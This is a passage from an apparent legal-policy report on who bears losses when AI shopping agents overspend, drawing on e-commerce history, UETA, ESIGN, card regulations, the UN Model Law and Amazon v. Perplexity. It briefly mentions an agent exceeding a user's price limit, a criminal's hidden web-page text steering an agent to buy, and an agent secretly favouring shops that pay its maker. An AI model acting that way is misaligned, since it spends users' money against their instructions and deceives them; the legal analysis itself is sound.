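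Retailers came to like the rule. When the FTC asked in 2007 whether to keep it, the two main trade associations that replied both said yes. According to the FTC's 2011 notice, no commenter named a specific cost. One of the two, the Direct Marketing Association, credited the rule with making people more willing to buy at a distance. It also said its members had already built the requirements into their business practices, so the rule probably hurt mainly competitors who took customers' money and shipped nothing.

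The text did not explicitly include all internet orders until 2014, when few people still connected through a telephone line. There is no sign that the two-decade delay in updating the wording did any harm, since the trade associations had already been treating online orders as covered.

### How the buyer paid

Brandenberger used a Visa card, and so had the best protection available. According to the U.S. Code, Congress capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card at $50 in October 1970. In October 1974 it added the Fair Credit Billing Act to the *Consumer Credit Protection Act* (1968). Under the 1974 act, a cardholder can dispute a bill by writing to the bank that issued the card within sixty days of receiving the bill. The bank must investigate and answer within two billing cycles, and the cardholder need not pay the disputed amount in the meantime.

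The 1974 act treats goods that never arrived as a billing error, so it would have covered Brandenberger if his CD had gone missing. A buyer can hold the bank responsible for poor quality only if the purchase cost more than $50 and took place in their home state or within a hundred miles of their address. This protection would not have applied if the CD had arrived scratched, because it cost $12.48. Brandenberger probably would not have met the location requirement either, since he was in Philadelphia and ordered from New Hampshire.

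Banks often went further than the statute by using the card networks' own chargeback procedure, which takes the money back from the seller. They also charged sellers fees for chargebacks and could close the accounts of those who had too many. This did more than regulators could to keep ordinary web shops honest, because a bank could act without proving anything in court.

Debit cards were riskier because a thief could empty the customer's bank account before she noticed. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits her loss to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of finding out, and to $500 if she takes longer. If she fails to report an unauthorized withdrawal within sixty days of the statement that shows it, she can lose everything taken after those sixty days. The act also gives her no right to dispute a charge for goods that never arrived.

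Visa and MasterCard filled part of this gap. In 1997, under pressure from the press and Congress, both networks capped losses on their debit cards at $50. In 2000 Visa cut the cap to zero for most purchases, and MasterCard made a similar promise. So the private rule reached full strength about six years after the first encrypted web sale, in the same year as ESIGN. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) notes that these promises, like the networks' wider chargeback rights, exceed what federal law requires, and that the fees merchants pay to accept cards help fund them. Because the promises are private, the networks can change them.

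Buyers who mailed money orders had none of these protections. Most sellers on the early auction sites were private individuals who could not accept cards until services such as PayPal, which started in 1999, began to take card payments for them. If the goods never came, no bank could reverse the payment, and the buyer often had only the seller's e-mail address.

The best evidence on this group comes from the Internet Fraud Complaint Center, which the FBI and the non-profit National White Collar Crime Center opened in May 2000. In the centre's *Internet Auction Fraud* (2001), 48% of people reporting auction fraud had paid by money order and 32% by personal check. Only 6% had used a credit card, compared with 31% of people reporting internet fraud of all kinds. Fraudulent sellers had good reason to ask for money orders, but some of the difference may arise because buyers with cards got their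 money back from the bank and never contacted the centre. Either way, card law did not protect the great majority of people who complained about auctions.

### Ratings, insurance, escrow and seals

eBay had its own answer to dishonest sellers. In February 1996 it began letting buyers and sellers rate each other in public, so that a seller who cheated would lose future business. Honest sellers did earn something by it. In an experiment by Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and two colleagues, an established seller of vintage postcards offered matched lots under his own name and under new ones with no history. Buyers paid about 8% more when they could see his record.

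The ratings were less effective at exposing cheats. In an earlier study of eBay sales from 1999, Resnick and Zeckhauser found that buyers left feedback on about half of the sales, and less than 1% of that feedback was negative. That may partly reflect good service, but buyers also knew that a seller could retaliate by rating them badly. A seller with a bad reputation could also register again under a new name.

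eBay also insured buyers free of charge from 1999, for up to $200 less a $25 deductible. The insurance suited small losses. On the complaint centre's figures, someone who paid the average of $101 for a Beanie Baby that never came could recover about $76. The average victim of a laptop fraud had lost $1,280, and could recover $175.

Escrow would have protected the laptop buyer properly. The buyer pays an escrow company, which releases the money to the seller only once the goods have arrived. But escrow added a fee and several days to each sale, and few people used it. By about 2003 criminals were also setting up fake escrow websites, so buyers who chose escrow for safety could still lose their money.

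Privacy seals were probably the worst of the private rules. A website paid an organisation such as TRUSTe, founded in 1996, to check its privacy policy and then displayed a badge. The FTC cited schemes like this in the late 1990s, when it favoured self-regulation over a privacy statute for adults. Yet in a 2000 survey, it found seals on only about 8% of a random sample of sites. GeoCities was a TRUSTe member in 1998, when it became the subject of the FTC's first internet privacy case.

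Benjamin Edelman, an economist, later used a security company's ratings to compare sites with and without TRUSTe's certificate. He found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, perhaps because the sites that most needed a certificate were the most eager to buy one. In 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than a thousand of the annual checks it advertised.

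The private rules worked best when whoever ran them lost money from fraud and could also reverse payments. Card networks met both conditions. eBay met the first, since it needed buyers' trust, but it did not handle most payments until it bought PayPal in 2002. Companies that sold seals of approval to websites earned their fees from the sites they were supposed to police.

### What the early complaint figures can show

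Nobody counted online fraud systematically when it began, so there is no official baseline for 1994 to 1996. In 1997 the FTC set up Consumer Sentinel, a database of fraud complaints that police and consumer groups share, and the federal complaint centre followed in 2000. The National Consumers League, a private group, was taking online complaints by early 1996 but had no category for auctions that year.

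In its 2001 statement, the FTC gave its totals of internet fraud complaints for 1997, 1998 and 2000. The table shows them alongside estimates of online sales. The sales estimates for 1997 and 1998 are Commerce Department figures that appear in the FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999).

| Year | Internet fraud complaints | Online sales | Complaints per $1 million of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
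| 1997 | under 1,000 | about $3 billion | 0.3 at most |
| 1998 | up to 8,000 | about $9 billion | 0.9 at most |
| 2000 | over 25,000 | $25.8 billion | about 1.0 |

Complaints grew at least twenty-five-fold in three years, but most of the growth relative to sales came between 1997 and 1998. Consumer Sentinel went online in late 1997, and the FTC put a complaint form on its website in May 1998, so much of that jump may reflect easier reporting. After 1998, fraud seems to have grown about as fast as sales. The comparison is loose because the sales figures come from different estimates and leave out most of what private individuals sold each other at auction.

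Complaints about online auctions rose most steeply. The FTC (2000) counted 107 in 1997 and 10,700 in 1999. But InternetNews' *Consumer Group Warns About Possible Fraud at Auctions* (1998) reports that the National Consumers League received 1,152 complaints of internet fraud in 1997, nearly 30% of them about auctions. That makes about 340, three times the FTC's figure for that year, and the league thought its own numbers were probably far too low.

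The federal Internet Fraud Complaint Center published its first results in its *Six-Month Data Trends Report*. Between May and November 2000 it received 20,014 complaints and passed 6,087 of them to police and regulators. Nearly two-thirds of those it passed on concerned auctions. The median loss from internet fraud was $255. Only 23% of these complainants had already contacted the police or another government agency, so counts based on police reports would have missed most of them. The centre accepted complaints only through its website and did not at first require people to state how much they had lost.

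Later totals are also hard to interpret. The FBI's *New Report Shows What Internet Scams Cost Americans Most* (2002) gives 49,711 complaints for 2001, but many of these were about hacking or child pornography, and the centre referred only 16,775 as internet fraud.

The centre also tried to estimate how often auctions were fraudulent. It asked the auction sites, and concluded that less than 1% of more than 500 million sales a year led to a fraud report. One percent would be five million sales a year. In the first four months of 2001 the centre received just over 4,000 auction complaints. The true number of frauds lay somewhere between those figures, and the sites had reason to want the estimate to be low.

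Auction complaints to the FTC kept rising, from 51,000 in 2002 to more than 98,000 in 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet Auction Complaints Increase*. The value of goods sold on eBay more than doubled over the same two years, so the risk to a single buyer may not have grown. Complaint counts cannot include people who never noticed a loss, such as most members of the discount clubs, which were enrolling online shoppers throughout this period.

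### When a click makes a contract

ESIGN settled that an electronic contract could be valid, but courts used ordinary contract law to decide whether a particular customer had agreed to particular terms.

The first important case was *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which a federal appeals court decided in June 1996. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling about 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold to consumers at a lower price than to businesses. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the data over the internet. A notice on the box told buyers that there was a licence inside, and the licence limited them to non-commercial use. The software also showed the licence on screen and would not run until the user accepted it.

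Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote the opinion in ProCD v. Zeidenberg in 1996, the same year he gave the "law of the horse" talk. He reasoned that a seller may decide what counts as accepting its offer, and that ProCD's buyers accepted by using the software after a chance to read the terms and return the product. Zeidenberg had read the terms and kept using the software, so they bound him. Easterbrook applied the Uniform Commercial Code, which does not mention software, and compared the sale to buying an airline ticket. Other judges were less sure that terms a buyer sees only after paying should count, and in 2000 a federal court in Kansas declined to follow him in a case about a computer that came with terms in the box.

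*Specht v. Netscape*, decided by another federal appeals court in October 2002, limited when online terms could bind users. Netscape offered a free download manager, which visitors got by clicking a button. They could see a link to the licence only if they scrolled down the page. Several users sued, alleging that the program secretly reported their downloads to Netscape. The company argued that the licence required them to use private arbitration instead of the courts. The judges held that a reasonably careful person would not have known the terms were there, and that clicking the download button did not amount to accepting them.

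Together, the two cases gave web shops a usable rule. Terms bind a customer who had reasonable notice of them and did something that clearly showed agreement, which is why so many sites added a checkbox beside the link to their terms. The rule came eight years after the first encrypted web sale. It served sellers better than buyers, because hardly anyone reads the terms before ticking the box, and those terms could include an arbitration clause like Netscape's. It also did little for discount club members. A member might have argued that the page hid the terms, but hiring a lawyer would not have been worth it over $10 a month.

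### The first shopping bots

Programs that shop are almost as old as web shops. In 1995 Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, which looked up an album's price at several online music shops. About a third of the shops blocked it, presumably because they did not want to compete on price alone. BargainFinder checked each site for robots.txt, a file in which owners list what programs may not visit, and followed it.

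Robots.txt is a purely private rule, since no law requires anyone to obey it. Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, eventually disobeyed eBay's. It ran a site that let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once, and eBay supplied about 69% of the listings. eBay allowed this for a while, but the two companies could not agree on a licence. In November 1999 eBay told Bidder's Edge to stop and blocked 169 of the internet addresses it believed the company's program was using. Bidder's Edge got round the blocks by sending its requests through other people's computers.

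eBay sued in December, and on 24 May 2000 a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. The opinion, *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), relies on trespass to chattels, an old and little-used claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. The program made about 100,000 requests a day, which on either side's figures was under 2% of eBay's traffic, and eBay could not point to any lost customers or extra costs. The judge was not much impressed by its comparison with an army of robots marching into a shop. He granted the order mainly because other companies would copy Bidder's Edge if he refused, and their combined requests might then slow or crash the site.

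eBay got a court order against Bidder's Edge six months after its demand, which is fast compared with passing any statute. But the judge said he was "poorly suited" to decide how open the web should be, and shoppers who wanted to compare prices had no part in the case. Two months earlier, another federal court in California had dismissed Ticketmaster's similar trespass claim against a rival ticket site, ruling that copyright law displaced it. Bidder's Edge closed in 2001 and settled, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

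California's highest court narrowed the claim in 2003, in a case about a former Intel employee who sent mass e-mails to the company's staff. It held that unwanted use of a computer system is a trespass only if it damages the system or makes it work less well, or threatens to. The claim could still cover a company that copies millions of listings, but it is harder to apply to a program that visits a shop once to buy one thing for one customer, the kind of visit at issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

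## Rules on electronic agents from 1999 to 2024, applied to AI agents

BargainFinder and Bidder's Edge only collected information, but the computers that firms used for electronic data interchange could place and accept orders without anyone at either firm reading them. The drafters of UETA wanted to remove any doubt that such contracts were valid, and Congress put a similar clause in ESIGN. Both laws call a program that acts this way an electronic agent.

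A court would naturally start with those clauses if an AI agent bought the wrong thing. Suppose a woman in Ohio, which has adopted UETA, gives an AI agent her card details and tells it to buy her a printer for under $200 without checking with her before it orders. The agent buys a $480 printer from a shop's ordinary website, and it arrives two days later. The shop has done nothing wrong, and she has spent at least $280 more than she meant to.

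### What counts as an electronic agent

Section 2 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". The accompanying comments give an online bookshop's ordering system as an example. The definition is broad enough that both the AI agent and the shop's website in the printer purchase are electronic agents.

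The drafters thought of these programs as tools. They wrote that a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. They assumed that a program could act only within limits set in advance by its programming. But they thought it conceivable that, while the act was still in use, people would create agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They had in mind a computer that learns from experience and modifies its own instructions, an idea they took from a 1996 law review article. If such agents were created, they wrote, "courts may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

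That comment makes it easy for a court to treat an AI agent as an electronic agent, but it gives less guidance on the legal consequences. The drafters reasoned that people are responsible for their tools because a tool has no will of its own. They did not say whether the rule should still apply if that became doubtful, and left the question to judges.

ESIGN's definition is nearly the same, but it depends on whether a person reviewed the action "at the time of the action or response". This matters for agents that stop and ask for approval, as OpenAI's first checkout feature in ChatGPT did. If the woman had tapped a button to approve a $480 order, the order would have been her own act, and the rules on electronic agents would hardly matter.

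### The contract with the shop

Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Without this rule, the woman might have argued that there was no contract because nobody had meant to buy that printer. The drafters explained in a comment that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so it is enough that she set an agent to buy a printer.

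The price is not a problem either. At $480, the printer is below the $500 threshold at which the Uniform Commercial Code requires a signed writing, and above it the electronic order would have counted as one anyway.

ESIGN's clause on electronic agents is narrower. The U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". ESIGN has no test for when an action is attributable, so a court has to look to state law, usually UETA, or in New York the state's own statute and general contract law.

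Section 14 also leaves the terms of the contract to other law. Suppose the shop's terms require private arbitration, and the agent ticked the box to accept them. In *Specht v. Netscape* the judges asked whether a reasonably careful person would have known that the terms were there. An agent can process all the terms in seconds, but its user may never learn that they exist. A court might treat what the agent processed as notice to the user, as it would if an employee had read the terms, or it might find that the user had no notice. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* lists the choice of governing terms among the problems that remain even when everyone agrees who the parties are.

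### Whose purchase it was

Under Section 9 of UETA, an electronic order is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which the shop can prove in any way. According to the drafters, a person's acts include those of her human agents and those of her tools. For example, if an owner programs a computer to order goods when stock reaches a certain level, the order is the owner's, just as it would be on paper. The drafters wanted to make sure that courts attributed orders to the person "operating or programing the machine" and never to the machine.

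In 1999 one firm usually both operated a system and had it programmed, as the owner of the stock computer did. The woman's agent runs on the servers of an AI company, which built it and can change how it behaves, while she only gives it tasks. The drafters' phrase could fit either of them. A court would almost certainly treat her as the buyer, since the order carried her name, address and card number and the AI company had no use for a printer. She would then have to pay for a purchase made by an agent whose workings the AI company controls.

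The other difficulty is that the stock computer did what its owner told it to do. The drafters described it as ordering within "particular parameters", but the printer was outside the parameters the woman had set. When a human assistant overspends, courts turn to the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An assistant told to spend less than $200 has no actual authority to spend $480, but his employer may still have to honour the purchase if her own conduct gave the shop good reason to believe he had it. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and handing someone a card can create it.

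Apparent authority does not fit the printer example well, because the shop probably thought the woman herself was clicking. It is also unclear whether agency law covers software at all. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of that law, describes an agent as someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that participants at its late-2025 symposium could not agree on whether a program can be an agent in this sense.

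If the agent is merely a tool, she is bound by the purchase whatever she told it. If it is more like an assistant, she has an argument that she isn't bound, though not a strong one, and she loses it if she keeps the printer after learning what happened. Most courts would probably treat the agent as a tool. UETA's drafters supported that view in their introduction, where they wrote that the actions of machines bind the people who use them even if nobody reviewed the transaction.

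### Undoing the purchase

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent cancel the order if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly, return the goods as the seller reasonably instructs, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller's terms cannot take this right away. The drafters had in mind someone who types 1,000 when she means 100, and they wanted to encourage sellers to add a confirmation screen, which protects the seller from this rule.

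The woman's software made the error, and the drafters wrote in their comment that the right covers only human mistakes. They called a program's mistake a "system error" and left it mostly to the general law of mistake. The shop's website presumably also showed a confirmation page, which the agent clicked through.

The Future of Privacy Forum reads section 10 more generously. It says users may be able to cancel purchases by AI agents that gave them no chance to correct an error, so it advises agent companies to add confirmation prompts. This reading has some basis, since an AI company's agent could count as "the electronic agent of another person". If the woman had typed $2,000 instead of $200 when instructing it, she would have made an error in dealing with that company's program. But section 10 requires the buyer to notify "the other person" and return the goods to them, which makes sense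 only if the company that runs the program is also the seller. The right therefore suits purchases through a shop's own AI assistant better than purchases from a shop by an independent agent.

Her remaining argument is mistake. In general, a court will release someone from a contract because of her own mistake only if the mistake was serious and she did not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be so harsh as to be unconscionable. The shop could not see the $200 limit, and $480 is an ordinary price for a printer. She also chose the agent and let it order unsupervised, so a court would probably hold that she took the risk. Her case would be stronger if the agent had ordered forty-eight printers for a home address, because the shop would then have had reason to suspect a mistake.

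Another paragraph of section 10 may become more useful. It applies when buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one of them follows it, that party can cancel an order containing an error that the procedure would have caught. The paragraph is not limited to human mistakes. Suppose a protocol attached the user's price limit to each order, and shops using the protocol had agreed to check it. A shop that skipped the check might then be unable to hold the woman to the $480. But her agent used an ordinary web page, so she and the shop had no such agreement. The same is presumably true of most agent orders placed through shops' own pages.

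### Paying by debit card

The woman may care more about getting her money back from the bank than about the contract. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces two federal rules that protect customers against payments they did not authorize. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Either could help her, depending on whether she authorized this payment.

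The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorized if a person other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. But if the customer has given someone her card or code, that person's transfers count as authorized until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. The bureau's official commentary says the customer is "fully liable" when, for example, a relative or co-worker she gave it to goes beyond her instructions.

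Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so a program is not a person. One could therefore conclude that the woman started the transfer herself, using a tool, or that the AI company is the person to whom she gave her card. Under either reading, she is liable for the whole $480. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the question of whether the customer or the bank is liable "largely settled". It says that someone who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank has broken its own security procedures.

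The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain and describes the position as "unclear, at best". It asks whether a customer who connects an agent has handed over her card. An agent might log in to a shop that already has the card on file and never handle the number. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized, so doubt should help the customer. But she would also need to show that she got no benefit, which is difficult if she has received the goods. As of November 2026 the CFPB had issued no rule or guidance on AI agents, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that helps shops fight chargebacks.

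People who use agents would lose less protection under Regulation E than Clemens (2026) warns in *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, written for the Center for Data Innovation. Clemens says they would lose the dispute rights they have for every other electronic transaction. But a customer who orders the wrong printer with her own debit card already has no right under federal law to make the bank refund it. By using an agent, she gives up protection against someone else spending her money without permission, which matters most when the agent does something she would never have done.

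### Paying by credit card

Regulation Z's looser test of authority helps the bank. Under *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), the use of a card is unauthorized only if the person using it has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* lets state law decide whether authority existed, so the question of whether the agent is a tool or an assistant comes up again. The comment gives the same example of a relative or co-worker who overspends, and the cardholder is liable for that too.

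A cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges is usually capped at $50, but the CFPB's commentary reduces it to zero for internet orders that use only the card number and other details printed on the card. If the buyer had authority, the cardholder owes the full amount.

Unlike someone paying by debit card, a credit card holder can also dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, as Goodwin points out. The shop delivered what it sold, but the woman could refuse the parcel and tell her bank that she never accepted it. If the bank agrees, it credits her account, and in practice the shop bears the loss. Goodwin thinks people who merely dislike what their agent chose will have an incentive to describe their complaint this way. Small shops would suffer most, because large ones can make the agent company take on the risk by contract.

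The cardholder's separate right to hold the bank responsible for a shop's failings adds little here, because the shop owes her nothing.

The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to pay with stablecoins, digital currencies meant to hold a steady value against the dollar, because the fees may be lower. It is doubtful whether Regulation E applies to those payments, and the card networks' own promises do not cover them. An agent that chooses the cheapest way to pay could therefore reduce its user's protection without her noticing.

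### The UN Model Law of 2024

UNCITRAL, the UN commission behind the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, has since written rules with AI in mind. Its *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) traces the project to 2018, when Czechia proposed that the commission's staff monitor legal developments in AI and self-executing contracts. A working group started from the rules in earlier UN texts, and the commission adopted the new Model Law by consensus at a session that ended on 12 July 2024, six months before OpenAI released Operator.

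The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without human review or intervention, including one whose behaviour is not fully predictable. Article 5 has much the same effect as section 14 of UETA. The staff's guide says the law is meant to supplement existing statutes on electronic transactions. It also warns that treating contracts that use such systems as ordinary electronic contracts with fewer people involved may hide obstacles to applying the old rules, particularly where AI makes complex decisions.

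Article 7 is clearer than UETA about whose act a purchase is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure governs. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, so the buyer would be the woman, not the AI company. She could not deny that the purchase was hers solely because the result was unexpected. Other law determines the consequences of the purchase.

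Article 8, on unexpected actions, would let the woman out of the contract if she could not reasonably have expected the purchase and the shop knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. She might meet the first condition, though a judge could reply that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes. She would fail the second because the shop never saw her limit. As with UETA's rule on error-detection procedures, her case would be stronger if the order had included her limit.

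The commission put article 8 in brackets, so countries can leave it out and enact the rest. Shops could also exclude it in their terms, since it applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties". UETA's right to undo a human error covers less, but a seller cannot remove it.

The markets where most of the new agents are on sale have not adopted the Model Law. Chargeflow's survey, which covered only the United States, the European Union and Britain, found that in November 2026 none of them had a law in force written for purchases by AI agents. American states have little reason to hurry to adopt the Model Law, because UETA already covers most of its mandatory articles.

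### Whether the old rules are enough

Lawyers who think existing law can handle AI agents have strong support on contracts. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* calls the legal basis for electronic transactions well established. Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* describes a project that goes further. Its first hypothesis is that UETA, ESIGN and similar laws can "easily be leveraged" to address many of the crucial problems with AI agents. CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology, lists the project without endorsing it. Another of the project's hypotheses is that a standard protocol would be a simple way to attribute an agent's actions to the right person, so even this optimistic view involves a new protocol as well as the existing statutes.

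The payments industry largely agrees. Clemens quotes Jodie Kelley, head of the Electronic Transactions Association, a payments trade group. She told a House committee in January 2026 that many existing principles, including authorization, consent and liability, apply to agents. Clemens expects courts to work out the details.

Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman argue that the legal system is not ready for software that makes contracts at machine speed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which introduces a podcast with them. McCormack is a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association, and Hoffman teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania. Their paper, which AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises, predicts that courts and regulators will apply doctrines designed for other purposes,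 with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. They want the companies building these systems to help design the legal infrastructure first. The association sells dispute resolution and would probably gain from such a plan, but that doesn't make the prediction wrong. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reported that an executive at the financial data company Akoya likewise told an industry panel in June 2026 that liability for shopping agents was still unsolved.

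Part of the disagreement is over which cases each side has in mind. The table shows how the likely answers change with the facts.

| What happened | Contract with the shop | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approved the $480 order on screen | Binding | Authorized | Authorized |
| The agent ordered alone and went over her limit | Probably binding | Probably authorized | Probably authorized, though she can try refusing the goods |
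| The agent ordered after she told her bank to end its access | Unclear | Unauthorized, if she gets no benefit | Unauthorized, if she gets no benefit |
| A criminal's hidden text on a web page caused the agent to order | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| A thief used her card number with his own agent | Not hers | Unauthorized, with a cap if she reports it in time | Unauthorized, and she owes nothing |

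The fourth case is hard because the old rules on fraud concern people who obtain the card. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who started it got the card or code by fraud or robbery. A criminal who hides instructions on a web page may never obtain the card. The Consumer Bankers Association raises the problem of compromised agents under both regulations but offers no answer.

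In the printer case, the law assigns the loss first to the user, who may be able to pass it to the shop if she paid by credit card. The rules don't settle whether she can recover it from the AI company, which is best able to stop agents from ignoring price limits. Goodwin treats this as the real risk and thinks the answer will depend on the facts of each case, such as what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

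She has several possible claims against the company, but none is easy to use. The company's terms of service probably make her responsible for purchases, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court may find terms that make the user responsible for everything unconscionable. Product liability law mainly covers dangerous products that injure people. If agency law applied, the company might owe her a duty to follow instructions and to disclose any payments from shops, but that depends on the same unsettled question about software. The general ban on deceptive practices could cover an agent that secretly favoured shops paying its maker, but not an honest mistake.

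Vaguer instructions make all of this harder. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's criteria but leaves her only one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She never mentioned connection times because no sensible person would need to be told. The agent arguably stayed within its instructions, so she cannot point to a limit it broke.

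The EU's fourteen-day right to cancel would solve the printer case without settling any of these questions, because the buyer would not need to prove that the agent had made a mistake. It would not solve the flight case, because the right does not cover passenger transport. American law has no general equivalent, so the woman in Ohio depends on the shop's returns policy.

Courts can fill the gaps, as Clemens expects, only if someone sues. A lawyer would cost far more than the $280 at stake, and most online services have arbitration clauses that stop customers from suing as a group. People at the bankers' symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue claims this small. The first precedents are more likely to come from disputes between companies, such as a shop and an agent's maker arguing over many chargebacks. Shoppers may have no part in these disputes, as they had none in eBay's case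 against Bidder's Edge.

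## New law and private rules for AI agents since 2025

The rules that would decide who pays for the $480 printer all date from before AI agents went on sale. Courts, legislators and payment companies have responded since then, but neither the United States nor the European Union yet has a law in force written for purchases by agents. The table sorts the main responses by status in early December 2026.

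| Measure | Status | Date | Effect on purchases by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Enacted | In force since 1 January 2026 | Defendants cannot argue that an AI system caused the harm on its own |
| EU product liability directive | Enacted | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Software makers must pay for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a bad purchase |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Court ruling | 4 August 2026 | Perplexity probably did not break computer fraud law by helping users shop on Amazon |
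| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Proposed | July 2026 | Large platforms would have to admit registered agents, which would owe duties to their users |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | 11 November 2026 | Users in the EU would choose when an agent must ask before buying |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Private | September 2025 | Users sign a record of what they have allowed the agent to buy |
| Visa and Mastercard programs for agents | Private | From April 2025 | Agents pay with restricted substitutes for the card number |

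### Two laws on liability

Under California's AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, anyone sued over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they took reasonable care, that something else caused the harm, or that someone else shares the blame.

UETA's drafters left judges to decide the legal consequences if programs became truly autonomous. California has now decided that a program's autonomy makes no difference, at least in a lawsuit over harm. The rule covers users as well as AI companies, so it could hurt a user who tried to blame her agent.

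AB 316 does not create a new right to sue. A Californian with an unwanted printer would still have to prove that the AI company broke a contract or failed to take reasonable care, and American courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. AB 316 will probably matter more when an AI system injures someone.

The EU's new product liability directive has a similar limit. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new one, adopted in October 2024, clearly counts software as a product and makes its maker liable for defects without proof of carelessness. But people can claim only for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. An agent's maker could be liable if the agent deleted its user's family photographs, but not if it bought the wrong printer. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

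In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law that might have done more for buyers. It would have made suing over AI easier under each country's own fault rules, some of which cover purely financial loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Attempts to override state law

Congress could override AB 316 and any later state laws on agents. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Its exemption for laws that treat AI like other technology would probably have covered UETA, but not a law like AB 316, which singles AI out. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

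President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so AB 316 stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

ESIGN and CAN-SPAM also displaced state laws, but they replaced them with national rules. The ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 did not include any. If a similar ban passed, it would restrict the states, which have usually acted first. They had laws on electronic signatures and spam years before Congress did.

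### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon when a signed-in user tells it to. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of hiding when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when Amazon asked.

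Amazon sued in the federal district court that had ruled for eBay against Bidder's Edge, but it did not rely on trespass. It used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal statute against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. It was unclear whose permission counted, because customers had let Comet into their own accounts but Amazon had told it to stay out.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that it barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Amazon, which had refused access,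 likely to win whether or not its customers had agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had set some precedent in 2016, when it ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting users' Facebook data with their permission after Facebook told it to stop.

The injunction never took full effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it within about a week and threw it out on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

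The judges held that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, which let them avoid choosing between the customer's permission and Amazon's refusal. Their reasoning depended on how the product works. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), they describe the assistant taking screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. They say the assistant cannot "operate wholly independently".

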